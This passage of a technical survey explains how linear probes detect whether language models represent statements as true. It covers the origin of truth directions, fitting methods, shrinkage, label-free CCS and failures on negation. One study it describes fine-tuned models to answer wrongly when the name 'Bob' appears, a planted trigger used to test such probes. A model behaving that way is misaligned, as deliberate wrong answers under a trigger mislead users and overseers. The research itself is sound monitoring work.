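The last column is for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The other three models were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2b-it and Gemma-2-9b-it. In the arithmetic sets, a false result is off by 1 to 10, so the model cannot reject it just for being far too large or small.

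At layer 12, the layer chosen for similar models using the variance ratio, the probe for one-step sums has an AUROC of only about 0.65. The same kind of probe works well by layer 25, so someone who read only layer 12 might wrongly conclude that the model has no truth direction for arithmetic.

Statements that require counting over two cities behave like simple facts, probably because the model can check each city separately without counting. With three cities that shortcut no longer works, and AUROC falls from nearly 1 to about 0.8. It changes little with four or five cities, which suggests that the difficulty is counting itself rather than the number of facts.

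Probes stop transferring well between tasks at about the same point. At layer 25, a probe trained on single city facts transfers well to negations and conjunctions but poorly to the longer counting tasks. A probe trained on two-city counting scores only 0.57 on five-city counting, while one trained on five-city counting scores 0.82. So the five-city statements are partly separable, but along a different direction, or perhaps by a cue specific to that task.

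A probe trained on one-step sums has an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks, but does much worse on two-step sums and worse still on three-step ones. A probe trained on two-step sums also stays below 0.65 on three-step sums. The number of steps therefore seems to matter more than whether the subject is cities or numbers. In all four models, the probes transfer poorly to the harder factual tasks. The pattern also depends on the prompt, because asking the model to judge the statement changes the truth direction.

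The number of steps may not be the whole cause. Harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the same questions in their output. If a model cannot work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) in a single pass, there is no truth signal for a probe to find, so Vicidomini recommends testing the model's behaviour before probing it. The four models have between two and nine billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model, so larger models or reasoning models may manage more steps.

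### Why training would produce a truth direction

Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The truth direction therefore comes from training, even though the model is trained only to predict the next token.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that detects a false claim can predict the text better by giving more probability to other false claims. As evidence, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. Two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about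 twice as often as expected by chance (0.09% of pairs against 0.044%). This support is indirect, since an article can truthfully report that an event did not happen.

They then built a small version of the problem. Every training sequence has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "Paris France Tokyo Japan". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are drawn at random.

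Suppose there are 20 countries and ρ is 0.8. A model that doesn't use the first pair should give the correct final country a probability of 0.81 and each of the other 19 a probability of 0.01. Its average loss on the final country is 1.05. A model that distinguished true sequences from random ones would have a loss of zero on the true ones and ln 20, or 3.00, on the random ones, for an average of 0.60. Detecting whether "Paris France" is true therefore reduces the average loss by 0.45, even though no pair is labeled true or false.

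### How the toy model turns a mismatch into a direction

The toy transformer has one layer, with attention but no feed-forward part. Each token attends equally to itself and every token before it. A value matrix determines what each token contributes, and the layer adds the resulting sum to the residual stream. Normalisation then rescales the vector to length 1.

Every subject and attribute has two entries in the vector, one as an input and one as a possible next token. The vector in(Paris) has a 1 in the entry for Paris as an input, and out(France) has a 1 in the entry that raises the score of France as the next token. Each position also has a marker with its own entry.

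After training, "Paris" contributes out(France) − in(Paris), which adds a term for its country and subtracts one for the city. "France" contributes the opposite, in(Paris) − out(France). The table traces a true pair and a false pair up to the hidden state at the country's position. It sets all learned strengths to 1 and omits terms that depend only on position.

| Step | "Paris France" | "Paris Peru" |
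|---|---|---|
| Contribution of "Paris" | out(France) − in(Paris) | out(France) − in(Paris) |
| Contribution of the country | in(Paris) − out(France) | in(Lima) − out(Peru) |
| Sum of the two | 0 | Four entries of 1 or −1 |
| Squared length, including the country's own vector and the position marker | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 4 × ¼ = 3 |
| Position entry before normalisation | 1 | 1 |
| Position entry after normalisation | 1/√2 = 0.71 | 1/√3 = 0.58 |

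The factor of ¼ arises because attention averages over two tokens, which halves each leftover entry before squaring. What the model has stored about Paris cancels what appears in the text only in the true pair. The false pair's vector is therefore longer, so normalisation shrinks all its entries more, including the position marker, which has nothing to do with truth. A linear probe that uses only the position marker, with a cut-off of 0.64, separates every true pair from every false one.

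Without normalisation, no linear probe can separate the true pairs from the false ones. The hidden state is the sum of a part from the city and a part from the country, so the vectors for "Paris France" and "Lima Peru" have the same sum as those for "Paris Peru" and "Lima France". A linear probe's scores must add up in the same way, so it cannot put both true pairs above a cut-off and both false pairs below it. True and false pairs differ in vector length, but length is not a linear function of the vector's entries. Dividing each vector by its length allows a linear probe to detect the difference.

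The same cancellation helps the model predict the final token. After "Paris France Tokyo", nothing remains from the first pair, and Japan has the highest score. After "Paris Peru Tokyo", France remains in the vector and ties with Japan, while the vector's greater length reduces both scores. The model is therefore less confident, as it should be when a sequence has random attributes.

Normalisation also helps explain why the weights take this form. Because the total length is fixed, the model can raise the score of France by shrinking other entries, including the one for Paris. Ravfogel and colleagues show mathematically that a few steps of training are enough to produce the whole pattern, even when every training sequence is true. The cancelling pattern can therefore begin as a way of removing the first fact before predicting the second.

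### Memorising first, separating later

Ravfogel and colleagues found that learning had two phases when they trained all the parts of a one-layer model, including the token vectors and attention. With 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ at 0.99, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that stage, it gave the correct final attribute a high probability even after a false pair. True and false sequences became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the model's predictions after false pairs became less confident. As in the simpler toy model, the separation appeared only after normalisation.

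A higher ρ delayed the second phase, perhaps because detecting falsehood lowers the loss less when falsehood is rare. At 0.99, it lowers the loss by only about 0.06. The separation still appeared at 0.999 but not at 1, where a model that can adjust its attention learns to ignore the first pair.

The order was the same when the researchers trained small transformers with feed-forward layers on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of facts with true and false versions. Each model was trained on only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so this experiment cannot show why one direction would apply to many topics.

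### Trained language models

Llama-3-8B behaves as the co-occurrence idea predicts. It gave the correct completion of a third sentence about 4.6 times lower probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. This shows that false context affects the model's predictions, but not how the model detects that the context is false.

For a closer test, the researchers used checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia-6.9B. They measured how often the model completed a fact correctly, how much more uncertain its predictions were after false context than after true context, and how well a probe could distinguish the two contexts.

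| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The phases overlap much more in a real model than in the toy model. Separation starts to improve while the model is still learning facts, possibly because training keeps introducing new ones. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024), an earlier study of 360 checkpoints, also found that probe accuracy on TruthfulQA rose early in training, but then fluctuated.

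Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The toy model therefore shows that next-token training can produce a linear truth direction, but large models may form one through a different mechanism.

In all fourteen models Vicidomini measured, the output of attention at the peak layer separated true from false statements better than the output of the feed-forward part, though sometimes only slightly. This fits one part of the explanation, since attention would have to bring the subject and attribute together for any comparison. But he measured at the full stop, which can receive information about the statement only through attention, so attention was likely to have some advantage anyway.

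Models may also represent concepts as directions for more general reasons. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes theoretical work that attributes linear structure to the way models convert their final vectors into next-token probabilities. It also describes experiments in which linear relations between subjects and objects appear only when the two often occur together in the training text. These explanations could be true alongside the one based on the co-occurrence of true statements.

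The toy model leaves out much of what makes it difficult to judge whether a claim is true. Each subject has one attribute, whereas a real subject such as Paris has a mayor, a river and a population, and the model must recall the right one for each claim. False attributes are random, while real falsehoods are often plausible. No fact follows from another, so the model never has to infer that a city is in Europe because its country is. "True" in the toy means the attribute that most often follows a subject in training, so a misconception would count as true if it appeared more often than the correct answer. The toy can compare a claim only with an answer it has memorised, so it does not explain how a model checks a sum it has never seen.

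## How the direction is fitted

Once researchers have fixed the token and layer, they have one hidden state per training statement, each labelled true or false, and must choose the vector w and the cut-off. Most use difference of means, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) or logistic regression. All three methods produce linear probes that take the same amount of compute to run, but they can find very different directions from the same training data.

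### Difference of means

The simplest choice is the vector from the average false statement to the average true one:

δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

μ⁺ is the average hidden state of the true statements and μ⁻ is that of the false ones. Suppose the true statements are at (3, 1) and (1, 1) and the false ones at (0, 2) and (−2, 0). Then μ⁺ = (2, 1), μ⁻ = (−1, 1) and δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (3, 0). A statement's score is the dot product of its hidden state with δ. The usual cut-off is the score of the midpoint between the two averages, (0.5, 1), which is 1.5. A new statement at (1, 5) scores 3, so it is classified as true. This cut-off gives each statement the label of the closer average.

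The method has no settings to tune. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that it also benefits from paired data, because if every true statement has a false counterpart, whatever the two share cancels in the subtraction. Its weakness is that it uses only the averages and ignores how widely the statements scatter around them.

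### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, accounts for the scatter within each group. Along any direction w, the average scores of the two groups differ by w · δ, where δ is the difference between their average hidden states. The variance of the scores within a group is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual numbers in the hidden state, and its other entries measure how pairs of numbers vary together. Researchers estimate Σ by subtracting each group's average from its members and pooling the two groups.

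Fisher's ratio compares the squared separation with the variance:

J(w) = (w · δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

At the maximum the gradient is zero, which requires

(wᵀΣw) δ = (w · δ) Σw

Both brackets are ordinary numbers, so Σw must point along δ. Multiplying by the inverse matrix gives the solution, whose length doesn't matter:

w = Σ⁻¹δ

If the numbers in the hidden state vary independently, LDA divides each entry of δ by that number's variance. With δ = (1, 1) and variances of 4 and 0.25, w is (0.25, 4), so the number with the smaller variance gets sixteen times the weight. If the variances are also equal, LDA and difference of means give the same direction.

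The cut-off comes from a stronger assumption, that both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance Σ and differ only in their averages. The log-odds that a statement is true are then

ln [P(true | h) / P(false | h)] = δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m) + ln(π⁺/π⁻)

where m is the midpoint between the two averages and π⁺ and π⁻ are the shares of true and false statements. With equal shares the last term is zero, and the cut-off is again the score of the midpoint. The formula is linear in h only because the covariance is shared. Each group's log-density contains the term −½hᵀΣ⁻¹h, and the two terms cancel. If true and false statements had different covariances, the best boundary would be curved.

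Marks and Tegmark derive the same probe by starting from difference of means, which they call mass-mean probing, and adding a correction for interference from other features. The corrected score is δᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ is the within-class covariance, computed after subtracting μ⁺ from the true statements and μ⁻ from the false ones. Because Σ is symmetric, the score equals (Σ⁻¹δ) · h, so the corrected probe is LDA, as Marks and Tegmark note. They use the correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, and they use δ alone for every other dataset. The correction depends on how features vary together in the training data, and they may vary together differently in other datasets.

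### Logistic regression

Logistic regression doesn't estimate averages or covariances. It turns each score into a probability p_i with the logistic function and searches for the w and b that minimise the total binary cross-entropy (BCE), the loss used earlier for single tokens:

loss = Σ_i BCE(y_i, p_i)

Here y_i is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. There is no formula for the minimum, so software approaches it in small steps, each adding a multiple of Σ_i (y_i − p_i) h_i to w. A true statement with a probability of 0.99 contributes a hundredth of its vector to this sum, and one at 0.5 contributes half. The result therefore depends mostly on statements near the boundary. If w and b start at zero, every probability is 0.5, and for n statements, half of them true, the sum is (n/4)δ. The first step of logistic regression thus moves w along the difference of means, and later steps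 correct its direction.

If some linear probe classifies every training statement correctly, the loss has no minimum. Doubling that probe's w and b raises the probability of every correct label, so the loss can always go lower. During fitting, w keeps growing, but its direction converges. For example, two correctly classified statements with scores 1 and 3 units from the cut-off have losses of 0.31 and 0.05, a ratio of about 6. After w and b grow fivefold, the ratio is about 22,000, and almost all the remaining loss comes from the closer statement. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest statements on either side and is unaffected by statements further away.

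The distance to the limit shrinks only roughly as 1/log(number of steps), so going from a thousand steps to a million just halves it. Many researchers add a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss. This keeps w finite, but the solution is then generally not the maximum-margin one. A very strong penalty keeps w so close to zero that its direction is nearly δ again.

LDA assumes that the two classes are normally distributed with a shared covariance. Marks and Tegmark prove that under this assumption, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction as LDA, Σ⁻¹δ. This happens because the log-odds formula above has the form that logistic regression fits. In practice the data are finite and often separable, so the two methods can give different directions.

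The directions found by LDA and logistic regression can differ from the one along which hidden states move when a statement changes from false to true. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses "filter" for the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, and "pattern" for the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. LDA and logistic regression estimate a filter, while δ estimates a pattern. The distinction matters when researchers add a direction to hidden states to change the model's output, which a later section covers.

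### A worked example with a nuisance feature

A hidden state of two numbers is enough to show how the methods can differ. The first number depends on truth, on a nuisance feature that is unrelated to truth, and on noise. The second contains only the nuisance feature, which might be how well known a city is:

h₁ = t + n + e, h₂ = n

Here t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the nuisance n and the noise e are independent normal variables with variance 1. The averages for true and false statements are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so δ = (2, 0). The variance of h₁ is 2, the variance of h₂ is 1, and their covariance is 1, so Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]].

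The accuracy of any direction w is Φ(w · δ / 2√(wᵀΣw)) when there are equal numbers of true and false statements and the cut-off is at the midpoint. Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

1. **Difference of means.** w = (2, 0), so w · δ = 4 and wᵀΣw = 2 × 2² = 8. Accuracy is Φ(4/5.66) = Φ(0.71) = 76.0%.
2. **LDA.** The determinant of Σ is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, so Σ⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] and w = Σ⁻¹δ = (2, −2). Again w · δ = 4, but wᵀΣw = 8 + 4 − 8 = 4. Accuracy is Φ(4/4) = Φ(1) = 84.1%.

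The second number alone doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones, since its average is 0 for both. LDA gives it a weight of −2 because subtracting h₂ from h₁ removes the nuisance n and leaves t + e. For a true statement with n = −1.5 and e = 0.2, the hidden state is (−0.3, −1.5). Difference of means gives it a score of −0.6 and classifies it as false, while LDA gives it −0.6 + 3 = 2.4 and classifies it as true.

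Suppose that on new data the nuisance enters the first number with the opposite sign, so h₁ = t − n + e. The averages and variances stay the same, but the off-diagonal entries of Σ become −1. For difference of means, wᵀΣw is still 8 and accuracy is still 76.0%. For the LDA direction, wᵀΣw rises to 8 + 4 + 8 = 20 and accuracy falls to Φ(4/8.94) = Φ(0.45) = 67.3%, because subtracting h₂ now doubles the nuisance instead of removing it. Refitting LDA on the new data would give (2, 2) and return accuracy to 84.1%, but that requires new labels.

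Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) can use a feature that has no relation to truth, as long as that feature's relation to the other features holds. A test on data like the training data can't reveal the risk that this relation will change, because it still holds there and LDA's correction for covariance only helps.

However, LDA can sometimes be the safer choice. If the nuisance instead correlates with truth in the training data, averaging 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, while Σ keeps its original value, then δ = (3, 1) and the LDA direction is (2, −1). On similar data, difference of means reaches 84.1% accuracy and LDA 86.8%. On new data where the nuisance no longer correlates with truth, difference of means falls to 72.6% and LDA to 81.4%. Both fall because δ itself includes the false signal, but LDA falls less because it happens to remove part of that signal.

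This second case fits the main claim of *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). Whitening rescales the data so that their covariance becomes the identity matrix, and LDA is the same as taking the difference of means after whitening with Σ. Which method transfers better therefore depends on whether the datasets differ in the relation between nuisance and truth or in the relation among the features.

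### Thousands of dimensions, few statements

In the example, Σ was known exactly, but in practice it has to be estimated. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries (4,096 × 4,097 / 2). With 1,000 statements, the vectors left after subtracting the two averages span at most 998 directions, so the estimated variance is exactly zero in the other 3,098 or more. The estimated Σ is then singular, meaning that it has no inverse, and the LDA formula can't be used without one.

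Even with slightly more statements than dimensions, some estimated variances are far too small by chance, and inverting the covariance matrix turns them into huge weights. If a direction has a true variance of 1 and an estimated variance of 0.01, LDA gives it 100 times the weight it should have. The whitening paper finds poor performance for this reason when the number of statements equals the number of dimensions.

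#### Shrinkage

The standard remedy is to mix the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix:

Σ_α = (1 − α)Σ + αvI

Here v is the average variance of the numbers in the hidden state, I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. With v = 1 and α = 0.1, the estimated variance of 0.01 becomes 0.009 + 0.1 = 0.109, and the direction's excess weight drops from 100-fold to about 9-fold. Any α above zero makes the matrix invertible. Researchers choose α using validation data or use the Ledoit–Wolf rule, which calculates it from the training vectors.

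Shrinkage also provides a compromise between the two methods, since α = 0 is LDA and α = 1 gives the direction δ. In the worked example, α = 0.5 gives a direction of (2, −0.8):

| Direction | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy after the covariance changes sign |
|---|---|---|
| LDA (α = 0) | 84.1% | 67.3% |
| Halfway (α = 0.5) | 80.4% | 71.9% |
| Difference of means (α = 1) | 76.0% | 76.0% |

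How much shrinkage helps depends on the amount of data. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested probes on three models and three datasets of paired correct and incorrect texts. Mean AUROC was 0.834 for projection onto δ, 0.920 for LDA with shrinkage and 0.952 for penalised logistic regression, so shrinkage LDA closed 73% of the gap between projection and logistic regression. They conclude that much of the signal's apparent complexity comes from the difficulty of estimating a covariance in about 4,000 dimensions. They also found that removing δ from the hidden states reduced detection to chance. This is weak evidence for their claim that a single direction dominates, because once two groups have the same average, the best linear predictor is a constant, however many directions carried the signal before.

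By contrast, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues, 2026) used 280 to 600 training vectors per dimension, and shrinkage barely changed LDA.

Which fitting method works better also depends on the geometry of the vectors. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) classified texts using a few labelled examples per class. Shrinkage LDA beat the closest-average rule in all 16 settings on vectors from the model E5-Mistral, by 7.1 percentage points on average, but lost to it in all 16 on vectors from another model, BGE-large.

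Logistic regression needs no inverse, but it has a related problem. When dimensions far outnumber statements, the training data are almost always linearly separable, as *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out. This holds even for random labels, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that a probe has found truthfulness. The penalty λ‖w‖² helps by discouraging reliance on directions in which the data barely vary. According to *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted without a penalty tend to use directions that have no effect when researchers intervene on them.

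Whitening can undo this protection, because it stretches the low-variance directions until the penalty affects all directions equally. When Lee and colleagues whitened the hidden states before fitting a penalised logistic regression, AUROC dropped from 0.952 to 0.790.

#### Reducing the dimensions first

Another option is to project the hidden states onto a few directions and fit the probe to the projections. This loses less information than the drop in dimensions suggests, because hidden states vary mostly along a small number of directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that their data effectively occupy fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions in Llama-3.3-70B.

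Principal component analysis (PCA), the common way to choose the directions, keeps those with the most variance but ignores the labels, so it can discard the truth signal. In Lee and colleagues' data, the difference between the two groups' averages, δ, accounted for less than 3% of the total variance. Partial least squares instead chooses directions by how strongly they vary with the label, and with two groups its first direction is δ. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used partial least squares to reduce hidden states to eight dimensions, then compared each state's distances to the two averages. On TruthfulQA, this gave an AUROC of 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.94 for Llama-3.2-3B, within 0.02 of a linear probe's AUROC in the same eight dimensions.

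The retained directions may suit the training dataset better than other datasets. Bhandari and colleagues projected the 2,304-dimensional hidden states of Gemma-2-2b-it onto the directions along which they varied most on TriviaQA, and trained small neural networks on the result. With 64 directions, the networks kept 85% of their above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities. With 16, they kept 72% on TriviaQA and did no better than chance on PopQA.

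### Centring and splitting the data

Subtracting the average hidden state instead of learning the bias b changes neither the difference between the class means, δ, nor the covariance, Σ. For difference of means and LDA, it therefore only sets the cut-off. For logistic regression without b, it can also change the direction.

Centring matters more when the training data combine several topics. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of city statements and translations, and 80% of the city statements are true but only 20% of the translations are. Then δ is the truth difference plus 0.6 times the difference between the average city vector and the average translation vector, so the probe partly detects the topic. Centring each topic separately removes the topic difference, as does using equal numbers of true and false statements in each topic.

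One way to centre a new dataset is to subtract its own average. This removes a general offset but assumes that about half the statements are true. If 90% were true in the worked example, the average of h₁ would be 0.8. Difference of means with its cut-off at that average would then classify 44% of the true statements as false.

How researchers split the data determines which of these problems they can detect. With a random split, the training and test sets share the same nuisance features and the same correlations among them, and the validation data will favour too little shrinkage. In the table above, α = 0 looks best on similar data, but α = 1 is best on changed data. Holding out whole topics when choosing α or λ gives a better idea of which value will transfer.

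With random splits, a probe can also score well by learning the vocabulary. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the words of the Marks and Tegmark statements, without a language model. A linear classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, as would happen if it had learned to order the number words and then applied that order to the reversed question. On held-out "larger than" statements, the same ordering would look like knowledge of truth. The negated city statements cause another leak, since they repeat every city–country pair with the opposite label. A classifier that had memorised such pairs scored 35% on the negated statements, below chance. All statements about one city should therefore go on the same side of the split.

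Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested probes on datasets used in training, on new datasets for tasks seen in training, and on new tasks. With about 40 training datasets, probes trained on 10 examples from each did about as well as probes trained on 800 from each.

### How the methods compare

The studies below tested at least two of the methods on the same hidden states. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions without Bob and tested them on hard questions with Bob. They scored each probe by how much of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful behaviour it recovered. Bhandari and colleagues appended "True" or "False" to a model's answer and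 trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. This balances the labels so that features of the answer alone, such as its length, can't predict them.

| Study and measure | Test data | Difference of means | LDA | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, AUROC | Same dataset | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Liu and colleagues, accuracy | Same datasets | 72% | Not tested | 79% |
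| Liu and colleagues, accuracy | New tasks | 70% | Not tested | 69% |
| Mallen and colleagues, share of gap | Harder questions, with Bob | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, Gemma, AUROC | Same dataset | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, Gemma, AUROC | New dataset (HaluEval) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, Qwen, AUROC | Same dataset | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
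| Bhandari and colleagues, Qwen, AUROC | New dataset (PopQA) | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Difference of means always performs worst on data like the training data. Its disadvantage usually shrinks on new data and sometimes disappears, as the worked example suggests. LDA still beat difference of means in four of the six combinations of model and new dataset that Bhandari and colleagues tested, and both exceptions were for Qwen. PopQA is also an awkward test, because the models often asked for clarification and the scoring counted that as a wrong answer. Model size may also matter. Marks and Tegmark found that difference of means generalised worse than logistic regression in the 7B version of LLaMA-2 but about as well in the 13B and 70B versions.

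#### The comparison by Ying and colleagues

Ying and colleagues compared all three methods together with ways of combining tokens. Their statements cover five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They judged each probe by its average AUROC on kinds of truth other than the one it was trained on. The search in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had three stages:

1. Using logistic regression on the average hidden state over all tokens of each response, they tested every fifth layer and kept the best five.
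2. At those layers, they tried difference of means, logistic regression and LDA, each trained on the last token, on the average over tokens, or on every token separately.
3. For the winner, they tried six penalty strengths from 10⁻⁶ to 10,000.

One group of researchers chose logistic regression trained on hidden states averaged over tokens, at layer 33, with a regularization penalty of 10⁻⁴. Because they selected for transfer between kinds of truth, their result is better evidence for logistic regression than a high score on one dataset. But logistic regression and token averaging both had an advantage, because the researchers first chose layers that suited logistic regression and then tested every probe on averaged tokens, regardless of its training input. For their other language models, they tuned only the layer and did not repeat the comparison.

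Averaging can dilute the signal from a single false claim, but it succeeds here because most of these responses are one short statement with little unrelated text. The result could be different for longer answers. Bajwa and Poesio paired each of difference of means and logistic regression with several ways of combining tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that the best pairing depended on the behaviour being detected and on the data.

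The penalty can affect conclusions as well as scores. Ying and colleagues report that chat training moves the direction for one kind of lie away from the other truth directions. In the Qwen models, they found this shift only with a penalty of 1, not with the 10⁻⁴ they had chosen.

### Contrast-consistent search: fitting without labels

All the methods so far need labels, which people can't supply for questions they can't answer. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, relies only on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Before fitting, it subtracts the average "Yes" vector from the "Yes" versions of the questions and the average "No" vector from the "No" versions. Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two groups would be the final word. A linear probe with a logistic function then gives the two versions probabilities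 p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average over questions of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss penalizes pairs whose two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second is the square of the smaller probability, and without it a probe that always answered 0.5 would have zero loss. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two values of 0.5 give 0.25, and two values of 0.9 give 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. The loss is the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout, so researchers still need outside information to decide which end of the direction means "true". On average, the probe's accuracy was 12.5 percentage points below that of logistic regression trained with labels on the same pairs.

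The main objection is that many features besides truth satisfy the same conditions. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, there is a probe with zero loss. It outputs 1 and 0 for the pair when the property holds, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training will find it, so they also ran experiments.

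One experiment tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) on pairs made by completing each film review prompt with "positive" and with "negative". Each prompt also included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The two versions of a prompt differ in whether the completed statement is true, but also in whether it agrees with Alice, and CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When each prompt instead ended with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many training runs identified the random word perfectly.

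Simpler methods without labels, including PCA on the differences between the paired vectors, failed in the same way. PCA is also about 97% as effective as CCS on the original data, which suggests that most of CCS's performance comes from the pairs and that its special loss adds little. Subtracting the two averages removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference is not necessarily knowledge.

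In tests by Mallen and colleagues, CCS recovered 0.54 of the gap when trained on easy questions without Bob. It recovered only 0.15 when its training data also included the questions with Bob, which a method that needs no labels should be able to use. Logistic regression on the same kind of pairs, with labels for only the easy questions, recovered 0.75.

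## Negation and likely wording as false signals of truth

In statements like "The city of Paris is in France", truth correlates with other features that a probe could learn instead. For example, the city and country in a true statement are associated with each other, and the last word is usually one to which the model gives a high probability. Inserting "not" reverses a statement's truth but keeps most of its other features the same, so negated statements are a good test of what a probe has learned.

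### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on LLaMA-30B, again with small neural networks as probes. They then negated some of the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

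| Test statements | Negated statements in training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | None | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Scientific facts, negated | None | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Scientific facts, negated | About companies | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | None | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Companies, negated | None | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Companies, negated | About scientific facts | 60% | 63% | 57% |

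When the training data contained no negated statements, five of the six accuracies on negated statements were below 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned some feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. One candidate they list is "true and contains no negation". But a probe for that feature would call every negated statement false and be right about half the time. An accuracy of 37% means that the probe mislabels negated statements more often than not, which needs a different explanation.

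Adding negated statements on another topic to the training data helped only a little. For the test on scientific facts, however, the training data contained just 550 negated statements alongside about 16,000 affirmative ones. It also included the affirmative versions of the test statements, with the opposite labels, which would mislead any probe that had partly memorised them.

### A general and a polarity-sensitive direction

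Bürger and colleagues explain the reversal with two truth directions instead of one. They approximate the hidden state a of a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average hidden state of the statement's dataset, which covers one topic and one polarity. The truth label τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the polarity p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both polarities. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, does so only for affirmative statements. Among negated statements, the false ones lie further along t_P than the true ones.

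| Statement | τ | p | τ·p | Do the city and country match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | 1 | −1 | No |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan. | 1 | −1 | −1 | No |

The last two columns show that τ·p in this dataset is 1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they do not, whatever the polarity. Marks and Tegmark suggest "close association" as a feature of this kind. If a layer's hidden states reflect the link between Paris and France but not yet the effect of "not", they would vary along t_P and hardly at all along t_G.

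To fit the two directions, Bürger and colleagues subtract μ from each hidden state and choose the t_G and t_P that minimise the total squared error, ‖a − μ − τ·t_G − τ·p·t_P‖² summed over all statements. This is ordinary least squares, so the solution has a formula. When each dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, and there are as many affirmative statements as negated ones, τ and τ·p are uncorrelated and the solution reduces to two averages:

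t_G = average of τ(a − μ)

t_P = average of τ·p(a − μ)

Differences of means give the same result. Let t_A be half the difference of means for the affirmative statements and t_N half the difference for the negated ones. Then t_G = (t_A + t_N)/2 and t_P = (t_A − t_N)/2.

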